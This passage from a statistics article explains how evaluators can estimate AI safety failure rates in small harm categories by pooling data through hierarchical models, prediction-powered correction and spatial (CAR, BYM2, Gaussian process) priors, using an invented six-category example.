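$$\sum_i \frac{(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot a_i - \hat p_i)^2}{\mathrm{SE}_i^2} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

The first part penalises predictions that are far from the raw rates, giving more weight to the rates that are estimated more precisely, and the second penalises large coefficients. With $\lambda = 0$ the method returns the raw rates, and with a very large $\lambda$ it returns the same average for every group. Cross-validation picks a value in between.

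The method was much more accurate than the raw rates, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower with about the right coverage. But its point estimates were only about as good as those of a James–Stein formula and a simple empirical Bayes method, neither of which used the attributes. The attributes were more useful for investigating why rates differ. Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether a combined group does worse than its separate attributes would predict. A safety team could similarly test whether jailbreaks raise the failure rate equally for all hazards. Herlihy and colleagues found no differences between groups in the system's rate of missed patients, which they sensibly attribute to small samples rather than equal treatment.

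Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, use the same attributes in a form closer to the nested model. For hazards $h$ and languages $l$, their approach would be

$$p_{hl} = m + c + a_h + b_l + e_{hl},$$

where $m$ is a default value, $c$ shifts every category by the same amount, $a_h$ and $b_l$ are the effects of the hazard and the language, and $e_{hl}$ is what is special about the combination. Each of the last four terms has a normal prior with its own variance. If only $e_{hl}$ varies, the categories are exchangeable, and if $e_{hl}$ is always zero, the attributes explain everything.

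The variances are chosen to minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the total squared error without knowing the true rates. It adds up how far pooling moves the raw rates, in units of their sampling error, and subtracts a term for the noise that pooling removes. The estimate rises if the rates move further than noise alone would justify.

With data from a single evaluation, SureMap always performed about as well as strong existing methods, and it clearly beat them in some settings with combined attributes. The gains were larger when organisations that had tested the same AI system on their own data shared their results. Even one additional organisation's results helped. SureMap needs only the average and the number of trials in each group, plus an estimate of the variance, so safety evaluators could share results this way without revealing their prompts. They would first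 need to adapt the method, because it assumes that single trials are equally variable in every group, and a trial with a 20% chance of failure has about 16 times the variance of one with a 1% chance.

The third study, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea to language models. It estimated the accuracy of four small models on the topics within several question-answering datasets. A machine-learning regression predicted accuracy from inputs that included embeddings of the questions, the model's confidence in its answers, and the identities of the model and task. Each raw rate was then pulled towards the regression's prediction by empirical Bayes. Across 1,000 repeated samples, this reduced the average squared error by about 30% compared with the raw rates and about 20% compared with the regression alone. The intervals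 were about 20% narrower.

Similarity between topics contributed little to these gains. Removing the embeddings or the task labels from the regression barely mattered, but removing the model's identity or its confidence scores had a larger effect, because the regression had mainly learned that some models are more accurate than others. It predicted nearly the same accuracy for a given model on every task, so the method was close to pooling each model's results towards that model's own average.

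Pooling was less accurate than the raw rates where data were plentiful. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large benchmark, its squared error was 60% higher. Fogliato and colleagues also point out that their intervals guarantee 95% coverage only on average across topics. The intervals for a few unusual topics could miss the true rate far more often, a serious limitation for anyone worried about one particular hazard.

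### Prediction-powered correction

Attributes describe whole categories, but an evaluator often also has information about each prompt. For example, an automated grader can score all of a system's responses, while people have time to check only a few. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two by averaging the grader's predictions over all the prompts and correcting the result by the grader's average error on the prompts that people checked.

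Suppose a category has 1,000 responses and the automated grader flags 8% of them. People check a random 100, in which they find 5 failures and the grader flagged 9. On this sample the grader's rate was 4 points too high, so the corrected estimate is $8\% - 4\% = 4\%$. The raw rate from the human labels alone is 5%. We can write the same calculation as

$$5\% + \lambda\,(8\% - 9\%),$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The sample happened to contain slightly more flagged responses than the full set, so the raw rate is probably a little too high, and the correction lowers it. With large samples, a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient causes no bias, because the error cancels out.

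A poor grader can still add noise. Estimating $\lambda$ from the data addresses this by setting it near zero when the predictions are useless, which leaves the raw rate nearly unchanged. The correction still uses only the category's own labels, so it remains imprecise when there are few of them. A hierarchical model can help by pooling the corrected rates instead of the raw ones.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, tested this combination on problems with many averages to estimate. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, a language model trained for the task supplied the predictions. The correction alone reduced the average squared error from 0.0243 to 0.0063. Pooling the corrected averages towards a common mean left the error at 0.0063, but pooling each towards its own average prediction reduced it to 0.0033.

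They also tried a deliberately flawed predictor on simulated data. Pulling the uncorrected averages towards its predictions made the squared error about 21% higher than with no pooling. Their full method, which first corrects the averages and accounts for the overlap between the correction and the target, reduced it by about 21%. An evaluator who uses an automated grader as the target for pooling should therefore keep enough human labels to find out how good the grader is.

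### A test on 34 types of task

The most complete test of these ideas on an AI benchmark is the September 2026 study by Kawano and colleagues. It measured accuracy, not safety failures, so it is indirect evidence about failure rates. They estimated the language model phi-4's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions per type, and repeated this for 100 random samples. The 34 types belong to five benchmarks, which gives a two-level taxonomy.

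They tried three sources of predictions, all from earlier AI systems that had answered the same questions. The first was the answers of a model specialized in mathematics, and the second was the answers of a small general-purpose model. The third was *historical difficulty*, the share of about 2,200 earlier systems that got the question right. Historical difficulty had a correlation of 0.61 with phi-4's results on individual questions, compared with 0.31 for the mathematics model and 0.33 for the general-purpose model.

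The predictions could help both by correcting each raw rate and by setting the value it is pulled towards. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, as Kawano and colleagues added each part of the method.

| Method | Maths specialist | Small generalist | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Raw rates, pooled towards a common average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
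| Corrected rates, no pooling | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Corrected rates, pooled towards a common average | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Corrected rates, pooled towards a regression on the predictions | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with an effect for each benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With historical difficulty, the full method reduced the typical error from 0.082 to 0.059 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is almost as accurate as raw rates from twice as many questions, which had an error of 0.056. Every method's 95% intervals had coverage between 93% and 95%, so the gain didn't come from overconfidence.

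The taxonomy, added in the last step of the table, helped most with the maths specialist, whose own results were a good guide on some benchmarks and a poor one on others. The specialist did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, and an effect for each benchmark can account for errors like that. With historical difficulty, the taxonomy reduced the error by only 0.1 points because little was left to explain. Without any predictions, pooling along the taxonomy reduced the error from 8.2 to 7.8, about twice the gain from a common average but still small.

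The small generalist's answers were almost useless for correcting the raw rates, since a correlation of 0.33 can remove at most about a tenth of the sampling variance. But its average accuracy on a type of task predicted phi-4's well, and pooling towards a prediction based on that average reduced the error to 7.1. A cheap grader that is often wrong about single responses might also be a good guide to which categories have high failure rates, though only if its errors don't vary much between categories.

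Tuning $\lambda$ also helped. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, both weak predictors increased the error to about 10.5 points, well above that of the raw rates. Kawano and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at about a third, which avoided this increase.

### Why the common average barely helped

Pooling reduced the error of 18 baseball players' averages dramatically, but it did almost nothing for the 34 types of task. The own-data weight $w$ explains the difference. If the raw rate has a sampling variance of $s^2$ and the true values vary around their target with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error after pooling is

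$$\frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2} = w s^2.$$

Pooling therefore multiplies the typical error by $\sqrt{w}$, which makes little difference when $w$ is close to one.

Suppose phi-4's true accuracy varies across task types with a standard deviation of 25 points. With a sampling error of 8.2 points, the weight is $25^2/(25^2 + 8.2^2)$, or 90%, and even ideal pooling would reduce the error only to 7.8. If historical difficulty predicts accuracy well enough to reduce the spread to 10 points, the weight falls to 60% and the error to 6.3. The actual errors without the correction step were 8.0 and 6.8, slightly worse than ideal, probably because the model estimates the spread and the sampling variances from the same small samples.

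By contrast, the baseball players' own records had a weight of only 21%, because differences in ability among professional players are small compared with the effect of luck over 45 turns at bat.

Failure rates could resemble either case. In the six-category example, with a mean of 5% and $k = 40$, the estimate for a category with 27 trials gives 40% of the weight to that category's own data. Pooling towards a common average would reduce the typical error from 4.2 percentage points to 2.7. Low failure rates leave less room for categories to differ in absolute terms, which favours pooling. But if a system refuses nearly everything in most categories and fails half the time in a few, the spread is large and a common average will be as unhelpful as it was for phi-4. The estimated spread shows which case applies, provided there are enough categories to estimate it.

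### Limits for safety data

The phi-4 study's method is harder to apply to a typical safety evaluation, because it models sampling error with a normal curve whose estimated variance is zero when a task type's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Kawano and colleagues ignored such types in each sample, and they left out entirely one type on which phi-4 answered every question correctly. They ignored fewer than one type per sample on average, but such types would be common in a safety evaluation. A category with a 5% failure rate has no failures in 27 trials about a quarter of the time, and one with a 1% failure rate has none about three-quarters of the time. Safety evaluators should therefore keep the binomial model for the failures and add the taxonomy and attributes on the logit scale.

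The other feature is random sampling. In a second study, Kawano and colleagues used 68,371 ratings that people gave to chatbot responses, and drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear. Estimated satisfaction was too low even in larger samples, and the 95% intervals covered the true value much less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered correction can't remove this bias unless it accounts for how the responses were selected. The same problem would affect failure rates estimated from conversations that users flagged or from the attacks that testers found most promising.

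The ratings also suggest that a taxonomy can make estimates worse when other useful information is available. They cover 63 categories, one for each combination of 21 language models and three types of conversation, with about 108 randomly sampled ratings in each. When an automated judge's predictions were the only extra information, adding an effect for each language model reduced the typical error from 2.3 to 1.9 points on the 100-point scale. When the analysis also included facts about each response, such as its length and whether the user had chosen it over the alternatives, adding those effects increased the error from 1.5 to 1.7 points.

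A plausible taxonomy can therefore make estimates worse once better information is available. Kawano and colleagues chose between the versions using a cross-validation score computed from the sampled data alone. Some of the improvement may be specific to this dataset, since people rated the responses they chose at 82 on average and the others at 54. Few safety evaluations have information about every response that is as useful as knowing whether it was chosen.

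## Spatial priors that pool each category with its neighbours

A taxonomy puts every category in exactly one family, which is awkward for a category like phishing that fits two. A graph avoids the problem by letting a category have any number of neighbours. Suppose the team links its six categories like this:

- Malware, phishing and credential theft are all neighbours of one another (A–B, A–C, B–C).
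- Payment fraud, identity fraud and fake reviews are too (D–E, D–F, E–F).
- Phishing and identity fraud are also neighbours (B–E), since phishing messages often ask for personal details.

A graph like this, or the matrix that records it, is an *adjacency structure*. A hierarchical model can use it to pull each category's estimate towards those of its neighbours. We assume for now that the links are correct.

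### Borrowing from bordering districts

Pooling with neighbours comes from disease mapping, where raw rates in small counties are as unreliable as those in small categories. Counties that share a border often share unmeasured causes of disease, such as similar jobs or pollution, so neighbouring counties may be a better guide to a county's true rate than the national average.

*Restricted Multivariate Spatial Modeling* (2026) traces the method to a 1987 study by Clayton and Kaldor, who used it to stabilize estimates of lip cancer rates in Scottish counties. They used a type of distribution that Julian Besag had described in 1974. In 1991, Besag, York and Mollié published a fully Bayesian version, which is still widely used in the field.

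Most disease models predict the number of cases relative to an expected number, but the same priors can be used for failure rates. In the logit-normal model, they replace the assumption that the category effects $u_i$ are independent. *Mapping Subnational Vulnerability to Inadequate Micronutrient Intake* (2026) uses one of these priors this way for proportions on the logit scale. However, almost all the evidence about how well the priors work comes from maps, and task categories have no borders to define which ones are neighbours.

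### The intrinsic CAR prior

A *conditional autoregressive* (CAR) prior describes what we would expect for one category if we knew the effects of all the others. In the simplest version, the *intrinsic* CAR prior, a category with $d_i$ neighbours has

$$u_i \mid \text{all other effects} \;\sim\; \text{Normal}\!\left(\bar u_i,\; \frac{\sigma^2}{d_i}\right),$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the average effect of its neighbours. If some links are stronger than others, $\bar u_i$ becomes a weighted average and $d_i$ becomes the sum of the weights. A small $\sigma^2$ keeps each category close to its neighbours. The variance also falls as the number of neighbours rises, so an evaluator who adds links makes the model pool more strongly.

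We can work through one step for credential theft, which had two failures in ten trials. We hold its neighbours, malware and phishing, at their raw rates of 6% and 7%.

1. The neighbours' logits are −2.75 and −2.59, with an average of −2.67. This is equivalent to a failure rate of 6.5%.
2. With $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and two neighbours, the prior variance is $0.5/2 = 0.25$.
3. The raw rate of 20% has a logit of −1.39 and a sampling variance of $1/(10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.625$.
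4. The weight on the category's own data is $0.25/(0.25 + 0.625)$, or 29%.
5. The new logit is $0.29 \times (-1.39) + 0.71 \times (-2.67) = -2.30$, which is a failure rate of about 9.1%.

With the binomial likelihood instead of the normal approximation, the same step gives 8.5%.

As in the exchangeable model, the approximation fails for fake reviews and identity fraud, whose raw logits are minus infinity. Here the two categories are also neighbours, so each would make the other's neighbour average infinite. The binomial likelihood avoids this because it uses only the number of failures and trials. For a category with no failures, the likelihood keeps increasing as the logit falls, but the category's neighbours keep the estimate finite.

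In practice the model estimates all the categories at once. The last column below shows the most probable logits, converted to rates, under the binomial likelihood, with $\sigma^2$ still fixed at 0.5.

| Category | Failures / trials | Pooled towards 5% | Pooled with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: malware | 12 / 200 | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| B: phishing | 7 / 100 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| C: credential theft | 2 / 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
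| D: payment fraud | 3 / 150 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| E: identity fraud | 0 / 50 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| F: fake reviews | 0 / 10 | 4.0% | 2.2% |

The estimate for fake reviews nearly halves because both of its neighbours have low rates. Identity fraud ends up slightly above fake reviews, even though it had no failures in fifty trials and fake reviews had none in only ten. Its link to phishing raises its estimate, and this increase is a mistake if the two categories should not be linked.

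### Why the effects must sum to zero

Another way to write the intrinsic CAR prior is as a penalty on the difference between every pair of neighbours:

$$\pi(u) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i \sim j}(u_i - u_j)^2\right),$$

where the sum covers each link once. Adding 1 to every effect leaves all the differences unchanged, so the prior has no preference about the overall level. The data can't settle it either, because raising every $u_i$ by 1 and lowering $\mu$ by 1 gives exactly the same failure rates.

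The usual solution is to require the effects to sum to zero. Then $\mu$ is the average logit of the six categories and the $u_i$ describe only how they differ. The prior is called "intrinsic" because it does not set the overall level of the effects.

The conditional variance of an effect depends only on the number of neighbours, but its total variance depends on the whole graph. In the six-category graph, the prior variance is $0.36\sigma^2$ for phishing and identity fraud and $0.69\sigma^2$ for the other four. The evaluator has therefore assumed, probably unintentionally, that phishing is closer to average than malware is.

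The differences are bigger on large maps. Martinez-Beneito, Adin and colleagues (2025), in *A proposal for homoscedastic modelling with conditional auto-regressive distributions*, calculated these variances for the municipalities of four Spanish regions. In each region, the largest variance was at least ten times the smallest. Municipalities on the border of a region, or with only one or two neighbours, tended to have the largest variances.

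They then fitted models to 100 sets of death records, covering different causes of death in men and women. The estimates tended to vary more between sets in places where the prior variance was high, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.52. A single map would rarely reveal this. They propose a reweighted prior that keeps the largest variance below 1.4 times the smallest. In simulations it reduced the error in the estimated risks by only about 1%, so the problem seems to matter more for which areas look extreme than for overall accuracy.

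In a safety evaluation, an unusual category linked to only one other category is the equivalent of a border municipality. Under the intrinsic CAR prior, it is more likely to get an extreme estimate just because of its position in the graph.

### Adjusting how much the neighbours matter

The intrinsic CAR prior assumes that all differences between categories follow the graph, even when the differences are random and neighbours are no more alike than other pairs. The *proper* CAR and *Leroux* priors each add a parameter that can weaken the neighbours' influence.

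| Prior | Conditional mean of $u_i$ | Conditional variance of $u_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic CAR | $\bar u_i$ | $\sigma^2/d_i$ |
| Proper CAR | $\rho\,\bar u_i$ | $\sigma^2/d_i$ |
| Leroux | $\dfrac{\lambda d_i}{1-\lambda+\lambda d_i}\,\bar u_i$ | $\dfrac{\sigma^2}{1-\lambda+\lambda d_i}$ |

In the proper CAR prior, $\rho$ usually lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 shrink the neighbours' average towards zero, which gives the prior a definite level. At $\rho = 1$ it is the intrinsic CAR prior. At $\rho = 0$ the categories are independent but not exchangeable, because a category with three neighbours has a smaller variance than one with two.

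The average correlation between neighbours can be much lower than $\rho$. In the six-category graph, it is 0.27 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.71 when $\rho = 0.9$. On the three graphs in *Spatial disease mapping using Directed Acyclic Graph Auto-Regressive (DAGAR) models* (2017), it stayed below 0.4 even with $\rho$ close to 1. An evaluator who chooses $\rho = 0.9$ to express strong similarity may therefore get a much weaker correlation than intended.

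The Leroux prior better handles the case without neighbour effects. It treats the categories as exchangeable, with variance $\sigma^2$, when $\lambda = 0$, and is the intrinsic CAR prior when $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the expected effect for credential theft is two-thirds of its neighbours' average.

Its weakness is that $\sigma^2$ changes meaning with $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ it is the ordinary between-category variance, and at $\lambda = 1$ it describes each category's variation around its neighbours. A prior on $\sigma$ that is sensible at one of these values can therefore be too tight or too loose at the other.

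Evaluators also need a prior for $\rho$ or $\lambda$, and many analysts use a uniform one. In *Modelling Access to Violence Against Women Support Centres in Apulia*, Cefalo, Calculli and Pollice (2026) derived penalised-complexity priors for both parameters, which favour no neighbour effect unless the data support one. They compared the intrinsic, proper and Leroux priors on four years of visits from 256 Italian municipalities. The Leroux prior scored best on predictive fit, and the new prior for $\lambda$ did slightly better than a uniform one. The data still left considerable uncertainty about $\lambda$.

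### BYM and BYM2

The 1991 model by Besag, York and Mollié, known as *BYM*, takes a different approach. It gives each category two effects and adds them:

$$u_i = s_i + v_i.$$

The $s_i$ have an intrinsic CAR prior with parameter $\sigma_s^2$, and the $v_i$ are independent normal effects with variance $\sigma_v^2$. A category can therefore resemble its neighbours and still have an effect of its own. Given $s_i$, the total effect $s_i + v_i$ has mean $s_i$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$.

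We can also find its mean and variance given the other categories' total effects. For any normal prior with mean zero, let $P$ be the inverse of the covariance matrix. Then

$$\mathrm{E}(u_i \mid \text{others}) = -\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{ii}}\,u_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u_i \mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{P_{ii}}.$$

The BYM covariance matrix is $\sigma_s^2 Q^- + \sigma_v^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. $Q$ has each category's number of neighbours on its diagonal, −1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. $Q$ has no ordinary inverse, so the formula uses its generalised inverse, $Q^-$.

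Simpson and colleagues point out two problems with BYM. The data depend only on the sum of the two effects, so it is hard to choose separate priors for them. The variance parameters are also on different scales, because $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of an effect, while $\sigma_s^2$ must be multiplied by a factor that depends on the graph to give one.

They therefore rewrote the model as *BYM2*:

$$u_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{1-\phi}\;v_i + \sqrt{\phi}\;s_i^*\right).$$

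Now $v_i$ is a standard normal effect, and $s_i^*$ is an intrinsic CAR effect rescaled to a typical variance of 1. The parameter $\sigma$ is the total between-category spread, and the *mixing proportion* $\phi$ is the share of the variance that comes from the graph. At $\phi = 0$ the categories are exchangeable, and at $\phi = 1$ all the variance comes from the graph. The covariance matrix is $\sigma^2\big((1-\phi)I + \phi Q_*^-\big)$, where $Q_*^-$ is the rescaled $Q^-$. The formulas above give the conditional means and variances.

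BYM2 can still smooth too much when neighbouring areas really differ and there is too little data to show it, as *Mapping Subnational Vulnerability to Inadequate Micronutrient Intake* warns. In *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026), BYM2 gave the shortest intervals for the Scottish lip cancer data, averaging 0.96 in length, compared with 1.65 for the direct estimates. But in a simulation with six exceptional areas out of 49, BYM2's error kept growing as those areas became more extreme.

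### Why BYM2 rescales the graph

Without rescaling, the same prior on $\sigma$ implies different amounts of variation on different graphs. *An intuitive Bayesian spatial model for disease mapping that accounts for scaling* (Riebler, Sørbye and colleagues, 2016) reports the typical variance of an intrinsic CAR effect with $\sigma^2 = 1$ on several maps. It is 0.29 and 0.40 in two German regions with 12 districts each, 0.56 for all 544 districts of Germany, and 4.78 for the 3,111 counties of the continental United States.

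The typical variance here is the geometric mean of the diagonal of $Q^-$. For the six-category graph it is

$$\big(0.694^4 \times 0.361^2\big)^{1/6} \approx 0.56.$$

BYM2 divides $Q^-$ by this number. In the worked example, $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ therefore gives a typical variance of only 0.28, or a standard deviation of 0.53 on the logit scale.

Small changes to the graph can greatly change the typical variance. If the team removed the link between phishing and identity fraud, two separate triangles would remain, and the typical variance within each would be 0.22 instead of 0.56. After rescaling, $\sigma$ means roughly the same thing with or without the link, so the evaluator can use the priors for $\sigma$ that suit an exchangeable model.

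Rescaling only fixes the typical variance. With $\phi = 1$, the prior variance for malware is still almost twice that for phishing.

### Reading $\phi$ and choosing its prior

A value of 0.5 means the graph accounts for about half of the variance between categories, not that neighbours have a correlation of 0.5. In the six-category graph, the correlation between malware and credential theft would be 0.29.

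Riebler and colleagues suggest a penalised-complexity prior with a two-thirds chance that $\phi$ is below 0.5. It favours exchangeable categories unless the data support the graph. The prior depends on the graph and has no simple formula, but INLA, a widely used package for fitting these models quickly, can calculate it.

BYM2 was tested on simulated data for the 366 districts of Sardinia, with 200 datasets for each setting. The average estimate of $\phi$ was 0.04 or 0.05 when the true differences between districts had no spatial structure, and between 0.90 and 0.93 when they were entirely spatial. The model can therefore distinguish these two extremes, at least with hundreds of areas and 15 or more expected cases in each.

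When every district had the same risk, there were no differences between districts to explain, and the average estimate of $\phi$ was 0.26. That value came from the prior, since a uniform prior gave about 0.5.

The real data from Sardinia were nearly as uninformative. They contained 619 cases of diabetes, fewer than two per district. The estimate of $\phi$ was 0.48, but its 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.98. With three other priors, the estimate went as high as 0.64, but the estimated risks hardly changed. The textbook chapter *Areal data* gets a similar result for lung cancer in Pennsylvania's 67 counties, where the estimate of $\phi$ is again 0.48, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.93.

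An evaluator with six categories and 24 failures will learn very little about $\phi$, so an estimate near the middle of the range isn't evidence that the graph explains half of the variation. Refitting the model with $\phi$ close to 0 and close to 1 is more useful because it shows whether any failure rate changes enough to affect a decision. In the invented data, fake reviews would be the main category to check.

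### Isolated categories and disconnected graphs

If a category has no neighbours ($d_i = 0$), the intrinsic CAR prior has infinite variance, so every logit is equally plausible before seeing the data. If the category also had no failures, which is when a small category most needs help from the prior, the likelihood doesn't rule out even the most extreme negative logits, so there is no valid posterior.

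WinBUGS by default sets the effect of an isolated area, one with no neighbours, to zero, which gives it the average rate whatever its own data show. With the Leroux prior, the effect of an isolated category has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/(1-\lambda)$. This is valid for $\lambda$ below 1, but the variance is ten times as large at $\lambda = 0.9$ as at $\lambda = 0$, so when the other categories are strongly similar, the isolated one is hardly pooled.

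Freni-Sterrantino, Ventrucci and Rue (2017), in *A note on intrinsic Conditional Autoregressive models for disconnected graphs*, recommend a better treatment:

1. Rescale each connected group of areas separately.
2. Make the effects sum to zero within each group.
3. Give each isolated area an ordinary normal prior with mean zero and the same typical variance as the groups.

BYM2 therefore pools an isolated category towards the overall average, as an exchangeable model would. In the Scottish data, three island counties have no neighbours. Their estimated risks were 3.1 to 3.5 times the expected level under the unscaled prior and 2.1 to 2.9 times with the recommended treatment, while the mainland estimates hardly changed.

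When there are several large groups, the sum-to-zero rule can stop the graph effects from capturing differences between them. If the link between phishing and identity fraud disappears, the rule forces the graph effects to average zero in each triangle. With only one $\mu$, those effects can't show that the technical attacks fail more often than the fraud categories. In BYM2 the independent effects can make up some of the difference, but they pull each category towards the overall average.

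The remedy is to give each group its own intercept. *Linking climate and dengue in the Philippines* (2025) does this for a map with 19 disconnected parts, but only for the seven that are larger than a single province. In the six-category example, though, the fraud group's level would be estimated from three failures in 210 trials. Drawing the intercepts from a shared distribution would let each group's data inform the other's estimate, as happens with families in a nested model.

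### Gaussian processes on distances

A graph needs a yes-or-no decision about each pair of categories, or at least a weight. A *Gaussian process* uses distances instead. It gives the effects a joint normal distribution in which the correlation between two categories falls as the distance $D_{ij}$ between them grows. A common choice is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_i, u_j) = \sigma^2 e^{-D_{ij}/\psi}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of every effect, so there is no need to rescale anything, and isolated categories aren't a special case. The range $\psi$ controls how quickly similarity fades. With only two categories, the conditional mean and variance are

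$$\mathrm{E}(u_1 \mid u_2) = e^{-D_{12}/\psi}\,u_2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u_1 \mid u_2) = \sigma^2\left(1 - e^{-2D_{12}/\psi}\right).$$

If the distance between two categories equals $\psi$, their effects have a correlation of 0.37, and knowing one effect reduces the variance of the other by only 14%. For more than two categories, the general formulas given for BYM apply.

A CAR prior specifies how a category depends on its neighbours when the rest are known, which then determines the overall correlations, whereas a Gaussian process specifies the correlations directly. Martinez-Beneito and colleagues explain that a prior can look sensible when judged by its conditional dependence but odd when judged by its correlations, or vice versa.

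A Gaussian process depends heavily on the distances between categories. The distance between malware and fake reviews is a matter of judgement, unlike the distance between two counties' centres, which can be measured. Some sets of distances don't produce a valid covariance matrix. With few categories, the data also constrain $\psi$ only weakly.

AI evaluators have already used Gaussian processes, though for individual prompts rather than categories. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses one to predict how a model will score on prompts it hasn't yet answered. It takes the correlations between prompts either from earlier models' scores on the same prompts or from embeddings of the prompts. It then chooses the prompts that will reduce the uncertainty most. On reasoning, safety and classification benchmarks, it needed 8 to 65 times fewer prompts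 than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true average.

Those savings come partly from choosing the prompts well and partly from the earlier models, so they don't show how much similarity between categories would help. The method also assumes normal errors in the scores, which fits rare failures poorly. But earlier results are a promising source of correlations between categories. These correlations can be negative if models that do well on one kind of prompt tend to do badly on another. The CAR priors described here can't represent a negative correlation between neighbours, because every link pulls two categories together.

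### How strongly each prior smooths

Retegui, Gelfand and colleagues (2025), in *On prior smoothing with discrete spatial data*, compared seven priors: independent effects, intrinsic CAR, proper CAR, Leroux, BYM, BYM2 and a Gaussian process. They wanted to predict how much each prior would smooth before seeing any data. Their measure, the *total conditional variance*, sums the variance of each area's effect given all the other effects. A smaller total should mean more smoothing.

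For the six-category graph, the total is $6\sigma^2$ with independent effects, $3.67\sigma^2$ with the Leroux prior at $\lambda = 0.5$, and $2.67\sigma^2$ with either the intrinsic CAR prior or the proper CAR prior for any value of $\rho$. The measure therefore reflects how tightly a prior constrains each category, but not the value it shrinks the category towards.

The actual smoothing was measured as the sum of squared distances between the raw and smoothed rates, divided by the sum that would result if every area got the same average rate. A value of 0% means no smoothing, and 100% means roughly complete pooling. With the intrinsic CAR prior on Spain's 47 mainland provinces, the figure fell from 89% at $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$ to 1.3% at $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The total conditional variance rose as expected, but it kept rising after the smoothing had almost stopped changing.

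They then estimated $\sigma^2$ from the data and compared all seven priors on simulated maps, with 1,000 datasets for each pattern of true rates. They divided Spain into 47, 100 or 300 areas and England into 106. The table shows the amount of smoothing for the pattern in which nearby areas were least alike.

| Prior | Spain, 47 areas | Spain, 100 areas | Spain, 300 areas | England, 106 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
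| Independent | 2.4% | 11.1% | 23.8% | 11.1% |
| Intrinsic CAR | 2.5% | 11.3% | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| Proper CAR | 2.4% | 11.1% | 24.1% | 10.5% |
| BYM | 2.5% | 11.4% | 23.9% | 10.5% |
| BYM2 | 2.5% | 11.4% | 24.1% | 10.5% |
| Leroux | 2.4% | 19.5% | 47.5% | 9.9% |
| Gaussian process | 2.4% | 16.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% |

With 47 areas, the choice of prior made almost no difference. With 100 or 300 areas in Spain, the Leroux prior smoothed most, followed by the Gaussian process, but in England the Leroux prior smoothed least. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a ranking of priors by how much they smooth on one graph will hold on another.

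The order was different again for real data on lung cancer deaths among Spanish women. With 300 areas and a prior that allowed only large values of $\sigma^2$, the Gaussian process smoothed most, at 79%, and BYM least, at 65%, with the Leroux prior in between. A prior that kept $\sigma^2$ below 0.01 raised smoothing to between 83% and 90%, with independent effects smoothing most. For most of the seven priors, changing the prior on $\sigma^2$ mattered at least as much as switching to a different type of prior.

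Retegui and colleagues compared the smoothed rates with the raw rates rather than the true ones, so none of these figures measures accuracy. They say they aren't trying to show which prior is best. More smoothing could mean less noise or more real differences lost.

Riebler and colleagues compared how well several of these priors fitted simulated data. The intrinsic CAR prior did worse than the others when the true differences had no spatial pattern, and independent effects did worse when they had one. The Leroux, BYM and BYM2 priors performed almost identically in both cases. This favours BYM2 for failure rates, because it fits about as well as the alternatives and its two parameters are much easier to interpret.

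## Deciding which categories are neighbours

Epidemiologists with the same map usually agree about which districts share a border, but evaluators with the same list of task categories may draw very different graphs, because linking categories means assuming that their failures share causes. Evaluators who link malware to phishing, for example, assume that the same gap in safety training or the same jailbreak affects both. Small categories depend most on this assumption, and they have too few trials to show when it is wrong.

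### What one wrong link does

Suppose the team also links credential theft to payment fraud, since criminals use stolen passwords to steal money. The chatbot could still fail on the two categories for different reasons, and we will assume that it does. The table uses the intrinsic CAR prior with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, as before.

| Category | Failures / trials | Original graph | With the wrong link |
|---|---|---|---|
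| A: malware | 12 / 200 | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| B: phishing | 7 / 100 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| C: credential theft | 2 / 10 | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| D: payment fraud | 3 / 150 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| E: identity fraud | 0 / 50 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| F: fake reviews | 0 / 10 | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Credential theft had by far the highest raw rate, but its estimate is now lower than malware's. The link lowers the estimate by bringing a category with a low rate into the neighbours' average and by adding a third neighbour, which reduces the prior variance from 0.25 to 0.17.

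More data reduces the error from a wrong link, but slowly. If credential theft had 20 failures in 100 trials, the wrong link would still lower its estimate from about 16% to 14%. Kimura (2025), in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, proves a similar result for a model that uses a graph of related classes to estimate how common each class is in new data. In large samples, the bias from a wrong graph shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. This result is little help for a category with ten trials, where the graph matters most.

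### Five sources of neighbours

| Source | What a link assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy siblings | Categories in one family fail for the same reasons | The families may follow laws or company departments |
| Shared attributes | A common tool, harm or attack route drives failures | A very common attribute links almost everything |
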